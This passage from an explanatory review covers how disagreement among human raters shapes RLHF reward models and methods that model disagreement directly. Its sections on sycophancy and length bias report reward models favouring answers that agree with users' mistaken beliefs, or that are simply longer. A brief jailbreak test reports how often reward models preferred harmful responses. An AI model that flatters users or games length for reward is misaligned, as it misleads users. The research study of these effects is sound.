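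Language models used as raters don't consistently agree more with either group. On the news summaries, Narayanan's automatic rater agreed with the experts far more than with the crowd, and using a model 64 times as large did not close the gap. On MultiPref, all three models Jha tested agreed more with the crowdworkers, by 4 to 7 percentage points. However, these models reversed their choice on 24% to 45% of comparisons when Jha swapped the order of the two responses, a much larger effect than the choice of human raters.

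Expertise in a general field may also differ from deep knowledge of a particular topic. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compared an automatic rater of research reports with people who had either broad or deep knowledge of the subject. The automatic rater's scores correlated better with the scores of people with broad knowledge. The deep experts seemed to have more specific expectations, such as how thoroughly a report should support a claim with citations. Developers who want a model to meet such expectations would need labels from people who have them, even if those people agree with one another no more than other raters do.

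## What happens when preferences are pooled into one reward

A reward model gives each response a single number, even when the raters whose choices it learned from disagreed. Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, and this formula determines how disagreement affects that number.

### What a split vote becomes

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each response has a reward r, and that raters choose response A over response B with probability

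P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Adding the same amount to both rewards changes nothing, so only the gap between them matters. If a share p of the choices went to A, the gap that fits best is

r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p))

An even split gives a gap of 0, a 60/40 split gives ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, and a 90/10 split gives 2.20.

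The formula has no term for who made each choice. A 60/40 split can arise because every rater wavers and picks A 60% of the time, or because 60% of raters always pick A and the other 40% always pick B. The gap is 0.41 in both cases. Either response will suit most people fairly well if the raters waver, but each will disappoint a large group if they firmly disagree.

Some developers keep only the majority label, which turns a 60/40 split into a unanimous vote. The formula then has no finite solution for the reward gap, because a larger gap always fits a unanimous vote better. In practice the gap stays finite, because a reward model has to fit thousands of pairs at once and training ends at some point.

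### From a 60/40 preference to nearly uniform output

Developers next adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher rewards, while limiting how far it moves from the original model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the ideal result of this step:

new probability ∝ original probability × exp(β × reward)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to," and β is the strength of the optimization. If the original model gives A and B equally often, then with a reward gap of 0.41, the odds of A become 1.5 to the power β.

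| Strength (β) | Share of responses that are A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 5 | 88% |
| 10 | 98% |
| 20 | 99.97% |

At a strength of 1, the model gives A and B in the same proportions as the raters chose them. At a strength of 10, it hardly ever gives the response that raters chose 40% of the time.

Developers can also generate several responses without changing the model and use the one with the highest reward. With ten responses to this request, they use A 99.9% of the time. The size of the reward gap makes no difference, so a 51/49 preference has the same effect as a 99/1 preference.

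Finished models do give very similar answers to open-ended requests. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. The answers formed two main clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around time as a weaver. The study did not isolate the cause. The models may have learned from the same web pages or from one another's output, so reward training may explain only part of the similarity.

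### Three responses and the Borda count

With three or more responses, the pooled reward can give the highest score to a response that loses a majority vote. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that Bradley-Terry rewards rank responses in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule that is equivalent to ranking each response by the average share of choices it wins against the others.

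Training adjusts each response's reward until its predicted average win rate matches the actual one. A higher reward always means a higher predicted average win rate, so ranking responses by reward gives the same order as ranking them by actual average win rate.

Suppose 55% of raters rank three responses, from best to worst, as A, B, C, and the other 45% rank them as B, C, A. The last column gives the best-fitting rewards, with A's reward set to zero.

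| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 55% | 0 |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% | 0.53 |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% | −0.99 |

Raters choose A over each rival more than half the time, yet B gets the highest reward. The formula predicts from these rewards that raters would choose B over A 63% of the time, but they actually do so 45% of the time. Strong optimization would then make the model almost always give B.

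B may still be a sensible choice, because no rater ranks it last, whereas 45% rank A last. The effect of C is harder to defend. Without C in the data, A would beat B by 55% to 45% and get the higher reward. Including C puts B first, because every rater prefers B to C and those comparisons raise B's reward.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the rule also gives raters an incentive to misreport their preferences. If the 55% who prefer A pretended to rank B last, the averages would be 55% for A, 50% for C and 45% for B, and A would come first.

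The proof assumes that data is unlimited and that every pair is compared equally often. Real datasets often have only two responses per request, and the reward model has to generalize from one request to another. The example is therefore better evidence of what pooling can do than of how often it has that effect.

Comparisons also don't record how much a choice matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of US aid for low-income students. Suppose including the information lowers each high-income user's benefit by 1 point and raises each low-income user's by 10. If 80% of users have high incomes, including it raises the average benefit by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points. But 80% of choices favor responses without it, so the pooled reward is lower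 for responses that include it.

The same paper proves that no method can always recover the average benefit from such choices alone. Pooling does give the right order if the differences between raters are random noise that is similar for every response. It goes wrong when a response matters far more to some people than to others.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also experimented with Anthropic's preference data, which combines choices about helpfulness with choices about harmlessness. They trained one reward model on each half of the data and a third on both halves, then tested all three on pairs of safe and harmful responses to jailbreaks, which are requests designed to trick a model into breaking its rules.

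| Training data | Harmful response preferred | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness choices | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness choices | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model scored helpfulness almost as accurately as the first one, but it still gave the higher score to a quarter of the harmful responses. Its training data didn't record which instruction each rater had followed, so it traded the two goals off against each other even where safety should have taken priority.

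### Length

Pooling keeps the tastes that most raters share. A preference for longer responses is a well-documented example.

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) studied RLHF in three settings and found that rewards rose largely because responses got longer. A reward based on length alone reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over supervised fine-tuning, so the measures of improvement may also have favored long responses. They traced the bias toward length mainly to reward models, which easily pick it up from preference data.

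Later methods reduce this bias. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a way to train the reward model so that its scores depend less on length. This worked better than subtracting a length penalty from an ordinary reward.

It is less clear how much to correct for length bias. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) presents another correction but leaves open whether people's preferences are independent of length. A thorough explanation is often longer than a vague one, and some users ask for detail, so removing all influence of length from the reward could also remove credit for some real quality.

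### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sharma and others, which found that raters were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, even after the researchers controlled for truthfulness and other qualities.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models favor responses that agree with the user. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief or an objection to the model's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that went along with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On about 30 to 40% of the questions, publicly available reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score.

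The researchers then generated several candidate responses to each question without telling the model whether to agree, and selected the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more candidates made the selected response more likely to endorse the mistake on questions where the reward favored agreement, and less likely on the rest. Optimization can therefore make a model more sycophantic on some questions and more truthful on others.

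The 30 to 40% figure describes reward models rather than the raters whose preferences trained them. A reward model may also favor a false answer because it has not learned the true one. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote a request also rates the responses, as in Anthropic's data collection, because people who hold a misconception may prefer responses that confirm it.

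Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward when a response endorses a false belief. They calculated the smallest penalty that would keep such agreement from rising above its level in the original model, but did not train a model with it. They cite a 2024 study by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

Penalizing a model for agreeing with users requires a reliable detector of agreement, which is hard to build because a response can support a belief just through what it emphasizes. Training against a faulty detector may teach the model to exploit the detector's errors. Developers also have to know that the user is wrong, and they seldom can when a user asks whether a poem is good.

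### Familiar wording

Raters also seem to prefer text that sounds familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. They measured familiarity by how probable a response was under a model that had only been through pretraining, and assumed that

reward = usefulness + α × ln(original probability) + noise

A positive α means raters favor more probable text when usefulness is the same. The researchers estimated α from 6,874 pairs of responses in Nvidia's HelpSteer dataset. The responses in each pair had the same correctness rating but could differ in overall helpfulness. The estimate was 0.57 with one pretrained model and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero.

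In the Bradley-Terry model, an α of 0.57 means that doubling the typical probability of each token in a response turns an even choice into roughly a 60/40 one in its favor. Some of this preference may be reasonable, since equally correct responses can differ in clarity, and clear writing may be more predictable.

Putting this reward into the earlier formula for the optimized model gives

new probability ∝ (original probability)^(1 + αβ) × exp(β × usefulness)

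The exponent is greater than 1, so probability shifts from rare responses to common ones. Suppose a model tells three equally good jokes 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. With an exponent of 5, the shares become 92%, 7% and 1% because of the jokes' familiarity, not their quality.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that more preference data would not help, because even a perfectly estimated reward would contain the raters' bias. But post-training does not always make output uniform. The same paper found that some models were more varied than the text they were meant to imitate, and that supervised fine-tuning could correct both too little variety and too much.

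Users can recover some variety by changing the request. *Verbalized Sampling* proposes asking for several responses, such as five jokes about coffee, along with their probabilities. In creative writing, this made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one response at a time. But *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the method did about as well as, or slightly worse than, simply asking for all the answers. Much of the gain may come from requesting several answers at once.

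Other methods change the training. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes some that keep good but rare responses when selecting preference data, and one that rewards novelty as well as usefulness.

### How reward models score contested pairs

*Diverging Preferences* examines samples of contested pairs from MultiPref and HelpSteer2, the successor to HelpSteer, to find out why raters disagreed. A pair was contested if raters disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. The table shows the main causes, and a pair can have more than one.

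| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Technical depth | 10% | 10% |

These shares are approximate, because the researchers' agreement about the causes had a kappa of only about 0.6. Still, most of the causes are matters of taste or interpretation rather than mistakes. The most common was how much detail to give. Raters as a group favor longer responses, but individuals differ in how long a response they want. Length is therefore a source of both shared bias and pattern noise, and correcting the shared bias would not settle the disagreement.

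The researchers then trained Bradley-Terry reward models on the two datasets, using either majority labels or every rater's choice. The next table shows the models' confidence, measured as the average probability that the formula assigns to the higher-scored response. A value of 0.50 would mean a tie.

| Type of pair | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all choices | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all choices |
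|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters agreed on a winner | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Most raters called it a tie | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Contested | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Strong preferences on both sides | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

The models treated pairs on which raters disagreed much like pairs on which they agreed. Training on every rater's choice made the models less confident overall but hardly better at distinguishing the two kinds of pair.

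The formula implies that a model trained on every choice should give contested pairs smaller gaps. But a reward model has to predict the split from the text of unseen responses, and these models evidently had not learned to. Contested pairs may also contain more obvious differences, such as one very short response and one very long one. A model that has learned a general preference for length would then give large gaps to the pairs that divide people. A real 60/40 split can therefore produce a gap well above 0.41.

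Jiang and colleagues studied disagreement with many more raters, collecting 25 judgments on each of 500 pairs of responses to open-ended requests. They compared the average preference with the scores of several kinds of automatic rater. The table gives correlations for all the pairs and for the 65% with the most disagreement.

| Automatic rater | All pairs | Most contested 65% |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 reward model | 0.40 | 0.17 |
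| INF-ORM reward model | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Skywork reward model (version 0.2) | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o, asked for an overall score | 0.24 | 0.03 |

The correlations were already low, and they fell further on responses where people disagreed. Jiang and colleagues conclude that automatic raters match human judgment less closely on such responses.

Part of the drop comes from how the pairs were selected. When people disagree strongly, the vote is nearly even, so the average preferences on these pairs are all close to zero. The same range restriction occurs among grant proposals that have passed a first screening. Even with 25 raters, the measured vote share on an evenly split pair has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. The correlation would therefore fall even for a reward model that perfectly predicted the whole population's average opinion. The confidence figures in *Diverging Preferences*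 don't have this problem, so they are stronger evidence that reward models overlook disagreement.

### Dropping contested items and outlying raters

Many developers treat disagreement as a sign of bad data and remove it. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes how Nvidia did this. At least three people rated each response for helpfulness and four other qualities on a five-point scale. If their helpfulness ratings were more than two points apart, two more people rated the response. Nvidia then kept the three ratings that were closest together and removed raters who consistently disagreed with others. It also dropped the roughly 10% of samples whose remaining helpfulness ratings still differed by more than two points. In total, it left out about half of the annotations.

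Kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.47 to 0.71 after the company clarified its instructions and made most of these changes, and to 0.79 after it dropped the contested samples. Clearer instructions probably produced some real improvement in agreement, but keeping the three closest of five ratings would raise kappa even if people rated at random. If five people give a response 0, 1, 3, 4 and 4, the three closest are 3, 4 and 4. Dropping the ratings from the two people who thought the response was poor raises the average from 2.4 to 3.7.

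The benefit was a small dataset that trained good reward models. Wang and colleagues trained the same language model on four datasets and tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench, a set of comparisons with known answers. The model trained on HelpSteer2 chose correctly 88.8% of the time, compared with 79.1% for the next best and 66.1% for the original HelpSteer, which had one rater per response. HelpSteer2 had newer responses and clearer instructions too, so the comparison does not show how much the filtering helped. RewardBench also can't measure what a reward model has lost on pairs that divide people, because each of its pairs has one right answer.

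Wang and colleagues acknowledge that raters may differ because of personal preferences rather than misunderstanding the task. They chose the two-point limit as a compromise between reducing noise and keeping data. Judging by the causes of disagreement in *Diverging Preferences*, such a limit removes many differences of taste along with some errors. It can also remove cases where one careful rater noticed a mistake that the others missed.

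Removing outlying raters can also erase a minority preference. Suppose 80% of raters prefer concise responses, 20% prefer detailed ones, and all are perfectly consistent. When two responses differ in length, a rater in the majority agrees with 80% of raters and one in the minority with only 20%. A rule that removes people with low agreement would exclude the minority first, however careful they were. An 80/20 split, which calls for a reward gap of 1.39, would then look like a unanimous preference.

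Nvidia later released the individual HelpSteer2 ratings, including those for the samples it had dropped, and *Diverging Preferences* studies them.

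## Methods that model disagreement, and when they beat averaging

Developers can use several ratings of an item without reducing them to a majority label or an average. The table lists the main ways to do this, starting with the one that keeps the least disagreement.

| Method | Data it needs | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting raters by accuracy | Several labels per item, with a code for each rater | The most probable label |
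| Soft labels | Several labels per item | The share of raters expected to give each label |
| Rewards with a mean and a variance | Preferences, plus ratings of single responses | An average reward and its spread |
| Distributional preference learning | Preferences | The probability of each possible reward |
| Models of individual raters | Many labels from each rater, with a code for each rater | A prediction for each person or group |

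### Weighting raters by accuracy

A simple average gives careful and careless raters the same influence. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each rater's error rates without knowing the correct answers. They applied the method to medical records, where several doctors may write down different answers from the same patient.

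The method assumes that every item has one true label. It starts with a guess for each item, such as the majority label, then treats the guesses as true and calculates how often each rater gives each answer to items with a given label. It uses these rates to update the probability of each label for each item, and repeats both steps until the results barely change.

*The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives a numerical example of how this can overturn a majority. Suppose "bank" means a riverside in 20% of sentences and a company in 80%, and three raters label one sentence.

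| Rater | Answer | Chance of this answer if "riverside" is true | Chance of this answer if "company" is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Riverside | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Ben | Riverside | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Cara | Company | 0.10 | 0.80 |

Multiplying the numbers in each column together, and then by how common that meaning is, gives 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975 for "riverside" and 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768 for "company." The probability of "riverside," the majority label, is therefore 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768) = 0.11. Even if the two meanings were equally common, the probability would be only 0.34, because Cara is the most reliable rater.

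Passonneau and Carpenter applied the method to the meanings of 45 words, with up to 25 crowdworkers labeling each sentence. Most of the resulting labels had a high estimated probability, even for words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly. The crowdsourced labels also cost less than half as much as the trained annotators'.

A word in a sentence usually has one intended meaning, but when raters' tastes differ, the same method can treat a consistent minority as inaccurate. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) showed this in *NUTMEG* with 150 simulated raters, 80% in one group and 20% in another, and five labels per item. As the groups disagreed on more items, majority voting and four methods that assume a single truth became worse at recovering the minority's labels.

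Their own method, NUTMEG, estimates a separate true label for each group and how often each rater ignores that label. In the simulation, it recovered both groups' labels well, and its estimates of raters' reliability correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for a similar method that assumes one true label per item. But the simulation matched NUTMEG's assumptions. The groups were known, and their members always agreed unless they answered at random, whereas real groups are less uniform.

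### Soft labels

A soft label is the proportion of raters who gave each answer. If three of five raters prefer response A, its soft label is 0.6. A model that predicts a probability p for A then has the training loss

loss = −0.6 ln(p) − 0.4 ln(1 − p)

which is smallest when p is 0.6. Training on the majority label would instead push p toward 1.

Soft labels from small panels are imprecise. If 60% of people prefer A, three randomly chosen raters will be unanimous 28% of the time. The model has to learn from many similar items to correct for this.

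*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han et al., 2026) compares Bradley-Terry reward models trained on soft labels with ones trained on majority labels. With data from HelpSteer3, a successor to HelpSteer2, soft labels gave slightly higher accuracy on RewardBench (79.4% vs. 77.7%). With MultiPref, they gave lower accuracy on RewardBench (71.7% vs. 75.9%) but higher on PPE-P, another set of preference comparisons (59.3% vs. 57.1%). RewardBench has only comparisons with one right answer, so a benefit from soft labels is unlikely to show up there.

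### Rewards with a mean and a variance

A soft label of 0.6 can mean that raters hardly distinguish two responses or that they hold strong opposing views. A mean-and-variance reward model tries to represent the difference. It gives each response an average reward μ and a standard deviation σ, and predicts

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z.

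Fang and colleagues prove that preferences alone can't determine the averages and standard deviations. Doubling all of them leaves every prediction unchanged, and so does adding a constant to every average. These changes are harmless by themselves because responses keep their order in both average and spread. But many requests have only two responses, which creates a practical difficulty. A 60/40 split shows only that the gap between the averages is 0.25 times the combined spread, so a small gap with little spread fits as well as a large gap with a lot. In the experiments, models trained only on preferences produced strongly correlated averages and spreads.

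The proposed solution adds two questions about each response on its own, which Fang and colleagues call anchors: does it meet a low standard, and does it meet a high one? Let τ₁ and τ₂ be the two standards, and let z₁ and z₂ be the points on a normal distribution that correspond to the shares of raters who say yes. Then

σ = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

μ = τ₁ + σz₁

Suppose the standards are −1 and 1. If 84% of raters say a story meets the low standard and 16% say it meets the high one, z₁ is 1 and z₂ is −1, so σ is 1 and μ is 0. If the shares for another story are 69% and 31%, z₁ is 0.5 and z₂ is −0.5, so σ is 2 and μ is again 0. The two stories have the same average, but raters disagree twice as much about the second.

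Anchors raised accuracy on RewardBench to 83.8% with the HelpSteer3 data and 80.4% with MultiPref, both well above soft labels. On PPE-P, anchors were slightly more accurate than soft labels with HelpSteer3 (61.4% compared with 60.9%) but less accurate with MultiPref (58.2% compared with 59.3%).

These gains may have little to do with disagreement. Existing datasets lack anchor ratings, so Fang and colleagues took them from a strong language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash in the results above. The anchored model may have done better because it learned from DeepSeek's judgment of quality, which the comparison models had no access to. Ratings from one language model also can't show how widely people's opinions vary, as ratings from a panel of people could.

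### Distributional preference learning

Siththaranjan and colleagues, who proved that ordinary reward models rank responses by Borda count, also proposed reward models that output a distribution. They tested one version that outputs a mean and variance, and a categorical version that assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced rewards. The categorical version can represent a response that half of raters love and half dislike. For example, response A might have a reward of 0 or 4 with equal probability, while response B always has a reward of 1. The model then predicts that raters will split evenly between them, although A has the higher average reward.

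The method also gives a warning when the data mixes different standards. Its measure resembles an intraclass correlation:

r² = variance of the average rewards / (variance of the average rewards + average variance within a response)

Siththaranjan and colleagues calculated r² on the same three sets of Anthropic's preference data as in their jailbreak test.

| Training data | r², mean-and-variance model | r², categorical model |
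|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness choices | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness choices | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions detected the mixture without knowing which instruction each rater had followed. But their r² values for the same data were quite different, so r² is more useful for comparing datasets under one model than as an absolute measure of disagreement.

A developer can also use the distribution to avoid responses that might be very bad. When Siththaranjan and colleagues scored each response by the bottom 1% of its distribution, the categorical model ranked the harmful response higher on 13.4% of jailbreaks, compared with 25.1% for an ordinary reward model trained on the same data. Accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. When they used the average reward instead, the categorical model did worse than the ordinary one, at 32.1%, so the benefit came from scoring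 by the bottom 1%. That rule makes sense for safety, but in creative writing it would penalize a joke that half of readers love and half dislike.

### Models of individual raters and groups

The most detailed methods predict how each rater would judge an item. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works on learning from disagreement, describes two main designs. One gives a shared model a separate output for each rater. The other represents each rater as a list of numbers, which makes it practical to include thousands of people who each labeled only a few items.

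The survey finds that the most successful methods use partial pooling, which estimates a rater's views from both that person's labels and everyone else's. A simple calculation shows why this helps. Let P be the variance of pattern noise and O the variance of occasion noise. Suppose a developer knows how the average rater judges each item and wants to predict how one rater's taste departs from that average on a certain kind of item. Ignoring the departure gives an expected squared error of P. Estimating it from the rater's own scores on n similar items gives an error of O/n. The rater's own scores are therefore better when

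n > O / P

For the hypothetical essay readers with firm tastes described earlier, P was 0.49 and O was 0.20, so one similar essay is enough. For the readers with weak tastes, P was 0.09 and O was 0.60, so it takes seven essays. Partial pooling avoids a sudden switch by giving the rater's own average a weight of P / (P + O/n), which rises as the rater labels more items.

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) applied this kind of model to toxic comments. The data contained 107,620 comments, each scored for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people from a pool of 17,280. The model predicts a rater's score from the text of the comment, the rater's groups, and the individual rater. A developer specifies the makeup of a jury, for example six women and six men. The program then draws many juries that fit, predicts every member's score, averages the scores within each jury, and takes the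 median of those averages.

A model that gave everyone the same prediction missed individual scores by an average of 0.90 points. Adding the raters' groups reduced the error to 0.81, and adding their individual identities reduced it to 0.61. The full model was also better at predicting the average score of ten particular people, with an error of 0.27 compared with 0.41. Some of the gain may come from learning who is harsh and who is lenient. Gordon and colleagues cite earlier work in which one fixed adjustment per rater greatly improved predictions, but they did not test how much their model improves on that adjustment.

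The researchers also asked moderators of online communities to choose juries. The juries chosen by the 16 moderators in the analysis changed 14% of the classifications. So the choice of raters affects the result, but the experiment had no independent standard for judging whether the new classifications were better.

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition called Learning with Disagreements, in which 15 teams predicted soft labels, individual raters' answers, or both. The table shows the errors in predicting individual answers, where 0 is perfect. The last column shows the error from always predicting the most common label.

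| Task | Raters | Average labels per rater | Best system's error | Simple rule's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating sarcasm | 872 | 37 | 0.156 | 0.239 |
| Detecting irony | 506 | 186 | 0.289 | 0.316 |
| Judging whether questions mean the same | 4 | 500 | 0.080 | 0.362 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 4 | 483 | 0.124 | 0.345 |

The systems did best on the two datasets with only four raters, each of whom gave hundreds of labels. Those datasets also included the raters' written explanations, which the best systems used. The number of labels per rater can't explain everything, since the irony task had five times as many as the sarcasm task but showed a smaller improvement.

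The winning team found that examples of a rater's earlier answers helped a lot, while demographic information made almost no difference. Another team, which used a smaller model, got better results by including raters' nationality and ethnicity. The three best systems first predicted individual raters' answers, then combined those predictions into soft labels. But every rater in the test had also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not show whether these methods work for new people, as a chatbot's developers would need them to.

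### What one label per item cannot show

Suppose many people each read a different joke from a large collection, and 30% say their joke isn't funny. This could be because 30% of the jokes are bad, because 30% of readers dislike this kind of humor, or because all the jokes are funny but readers press the wrong button 30% of the time. With one label per joke, all three explanations produce the same data. The table shows how often labels would match if the developer collected more labels.

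| Explanation | Two people read the same joke | One person reads the same joke twice |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of jokes are bad | 100% | 100% |
| 30% of readers dislike this humor | 58% | 100% |
| Readers make mistakes 30% of the time | 58% | 58% |

Differences in taste and random error can both produce a match rate of 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% between two readers, so the match rate can't distinguish them. As with the essay readers, a second judgment by the same person can. Judgments of related items can also help, because a reader who dislikes puns will reject most puns, while careless mistakes will fall on jokes of all kinds.

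Methods that model disagreement need a dataset with several raters per item and an anonymous code that links each rater's answers. The same raters should judge overlapping sets of items, and some items should appear twice. It also helps to record the exact instructions, the order of the responses and whether raters could declare a tie.

Raters' written explanations can reveal mistakes without a full retest. For VariErr, one of the datasets in the competition, four people labeled 500 pairs of sentences and explained each label. They later made 7,732 judgments about whether each combination of label and explanation was valid. A label was probably a mistake if the person who gave it later rejected their own explanation. If people accept explanations for two different labels, the item may have two valid readings.

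### The case for modeling disagreement

The main argument for these methods is that a majority label hides reasonable minority judgments and makes a model too confident. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines HateXplain, a set of 20,148 social media posts, each labeled by three crowdworkers as hate speech, offensive or normal. The raters disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. In 42.6% of the 950 test posts with disagreement, the raters were split only between "hate speech" and "offensive," so all three considered the post harmful but disagreed about whether it was hate speech.

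The raters had also highlighted the words that justified their choices. When two raters labeled one of these boundary posts differently, their highlights overlapped as much as when they chose the same label. This suggests that they noticed the same content but applied different thresholds. The overlap doesn't rule out carelessness, because someone could highlight an obvious slur and then choose a label without much thought. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that three raters per post are too few to separate differences in threshold from noise.

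They then trained three classifiers. The last column shows the average probability each classifier assigned to its wrong answers on boundary posts.

| Training method | Accuracy, all posts | Accuracy, posts with disagreement | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 69.1% | 57.9% | 0.71 |
| Soft labels | 69.1% | 57.7% | 0.65 |
| Separate output for each of 106 raters | 68.8% | 54.5% | 0.50 |

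Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that modeling disagreement doesn't solve the problem and that developers should change how they collect labels. But they measured accuracy against the majority label, which the other two methods are not designed to reproduce. They also averaged the 106 outputs into one prediction, and they note that this can remove minority views the separate outputs had learned. The clearest benefit is lower confidence on contested posts, which a moderation system could use to choose posts for human review.

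Another argument is that choosing one winner discards good answers. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysians judged three responses to each of 107 questions about local issues, with three people marking each response as acceptable or not. On 79% of the questions, at least two people accepted more than one response. Two answers can both be right. A model asked when Malaysia became independent could reasonably give 1957, when Malaya gained independence, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

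The 79% is weaker evidence than it appears, because participants accepted 65% of all responses. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of the questions would still have had more than one majority-approved response. The figure therefore doesn't show that participants recognized particular alternatives as valid. It also doesn't mainly reflect disagreement, since individual participants accepted more than one response 70% of the time. The study does show that asking which responses are acceptable can preserve information that a forced choice loses.

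### Objections and replies

Modeling disagreement takes more labels per item. A budget of 100,000 labels can cover 100,000 items once but only 20,000 items five times. Modeling raters individually also takes more computing. Collecting demographic information brings privacy risks and, as Xu and Jurgens warn, can make a model more likely to reproduce stereotypes about a group.

Developers can reduce these costs by collecting repeated labels for only a sample of items. If the sample shows little stable disagreement, they can label the rest once. Gordon and colleagues point out that their method works with datasets of the usual size and needs only a short survey of the raters. Saving a code for each rater takes almost no effort, and the competition results suggest that a person's earlier answers are often more useful than demographic details.

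A more serious objection is that a model may treat random error as a real difference of opinion. Xu and Jurgens cite a 2025 study in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. If all raters shared the same opinion on a yes-or-no question, but mistakes made two answers by the same person differ 25% of the time, three raters would split on 37.5% of items. A model trained on soft labels would then learn disagreement that does not exist.

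Ivey and colleagues designed NUTMEG to remove such errors before training, but it doesn't remove them completely. In their simulations, it overestimated disagreement between groups that disagreed very little. Retests are a more direct check and, unlike discarding outliers, don't penalize raters who consistently disagree with the majority.

The third objection is that modeling disagreement may only postpone the decision that a majority vote makes at the start, because a deployed model still has to give an answer. Choosing a response from a distribution of rewards requires a rule, such as one based on the average or the bottom 1%, and jury learning requires someone to choose the jury.

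Gordon and colleagues accept that someone must decide whose judgments count, and argue that developers should do so openly. With separate predictions for each rater, developers can see who would disagree with a decision and change the rule without collecting new labels. This is more useful to a platform whose communities have different standards than to a company that applies one fixed rule to everyone and never revisits it.

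The objection is also weaker for training data than for a single decision. A pretraining set can include both plain and ornate writing, even if readers disagree about which is better. A chatbot can ask how much detail someone wants, or offer two versions of a poem. In these cases, a developer can use information about disagreement for more than choosing a winner.

### Matching the method to the cause

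No single method suits every kind of disagreement, so it makes sense to look for the cause before choosing one.

| Cause | Evidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Independent error | Answers vary around a common view, and different people dissent each time | Average more ratings |
| Unclear instructions | Raters describe different tasks, and agreement rises after a rewrite | Rewrite the instructions and ask again |
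| Stable differences | The same people dissent in the same way on repeated and related items | Model individuals or groups |
| No settled preference | Answers change with the order or wording of the question | Set those answers aside |

Disagreement in one set of ratings can have all four causes. Suppose 20 raters compare a short and a detailed answer to a question about keeping bread fresh. Twelve prefer the short answer and eight prefer the detailed one. As before, this 60/40 split gives a reward gap of 0.41.

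The developer had told raters only to choose the "better" response. When the developer asks for reasons, three raters who chose the detailed answer say they were grading completeness, as in an exam. The developer rewrites the instructions to ask which answer the rater would prefer to receive. All three switch, making the vote 15 to 5.

A week later, the raters see the two answers several times in different orders. Four of them always choose whichever answer comes first. Two of these had voted for the short answer and two for the detailed one, so setting their votes aside leaves 13 to 3. A single changed choice would not justify setting a rater's vote aside, since it may reflect a weak preference.

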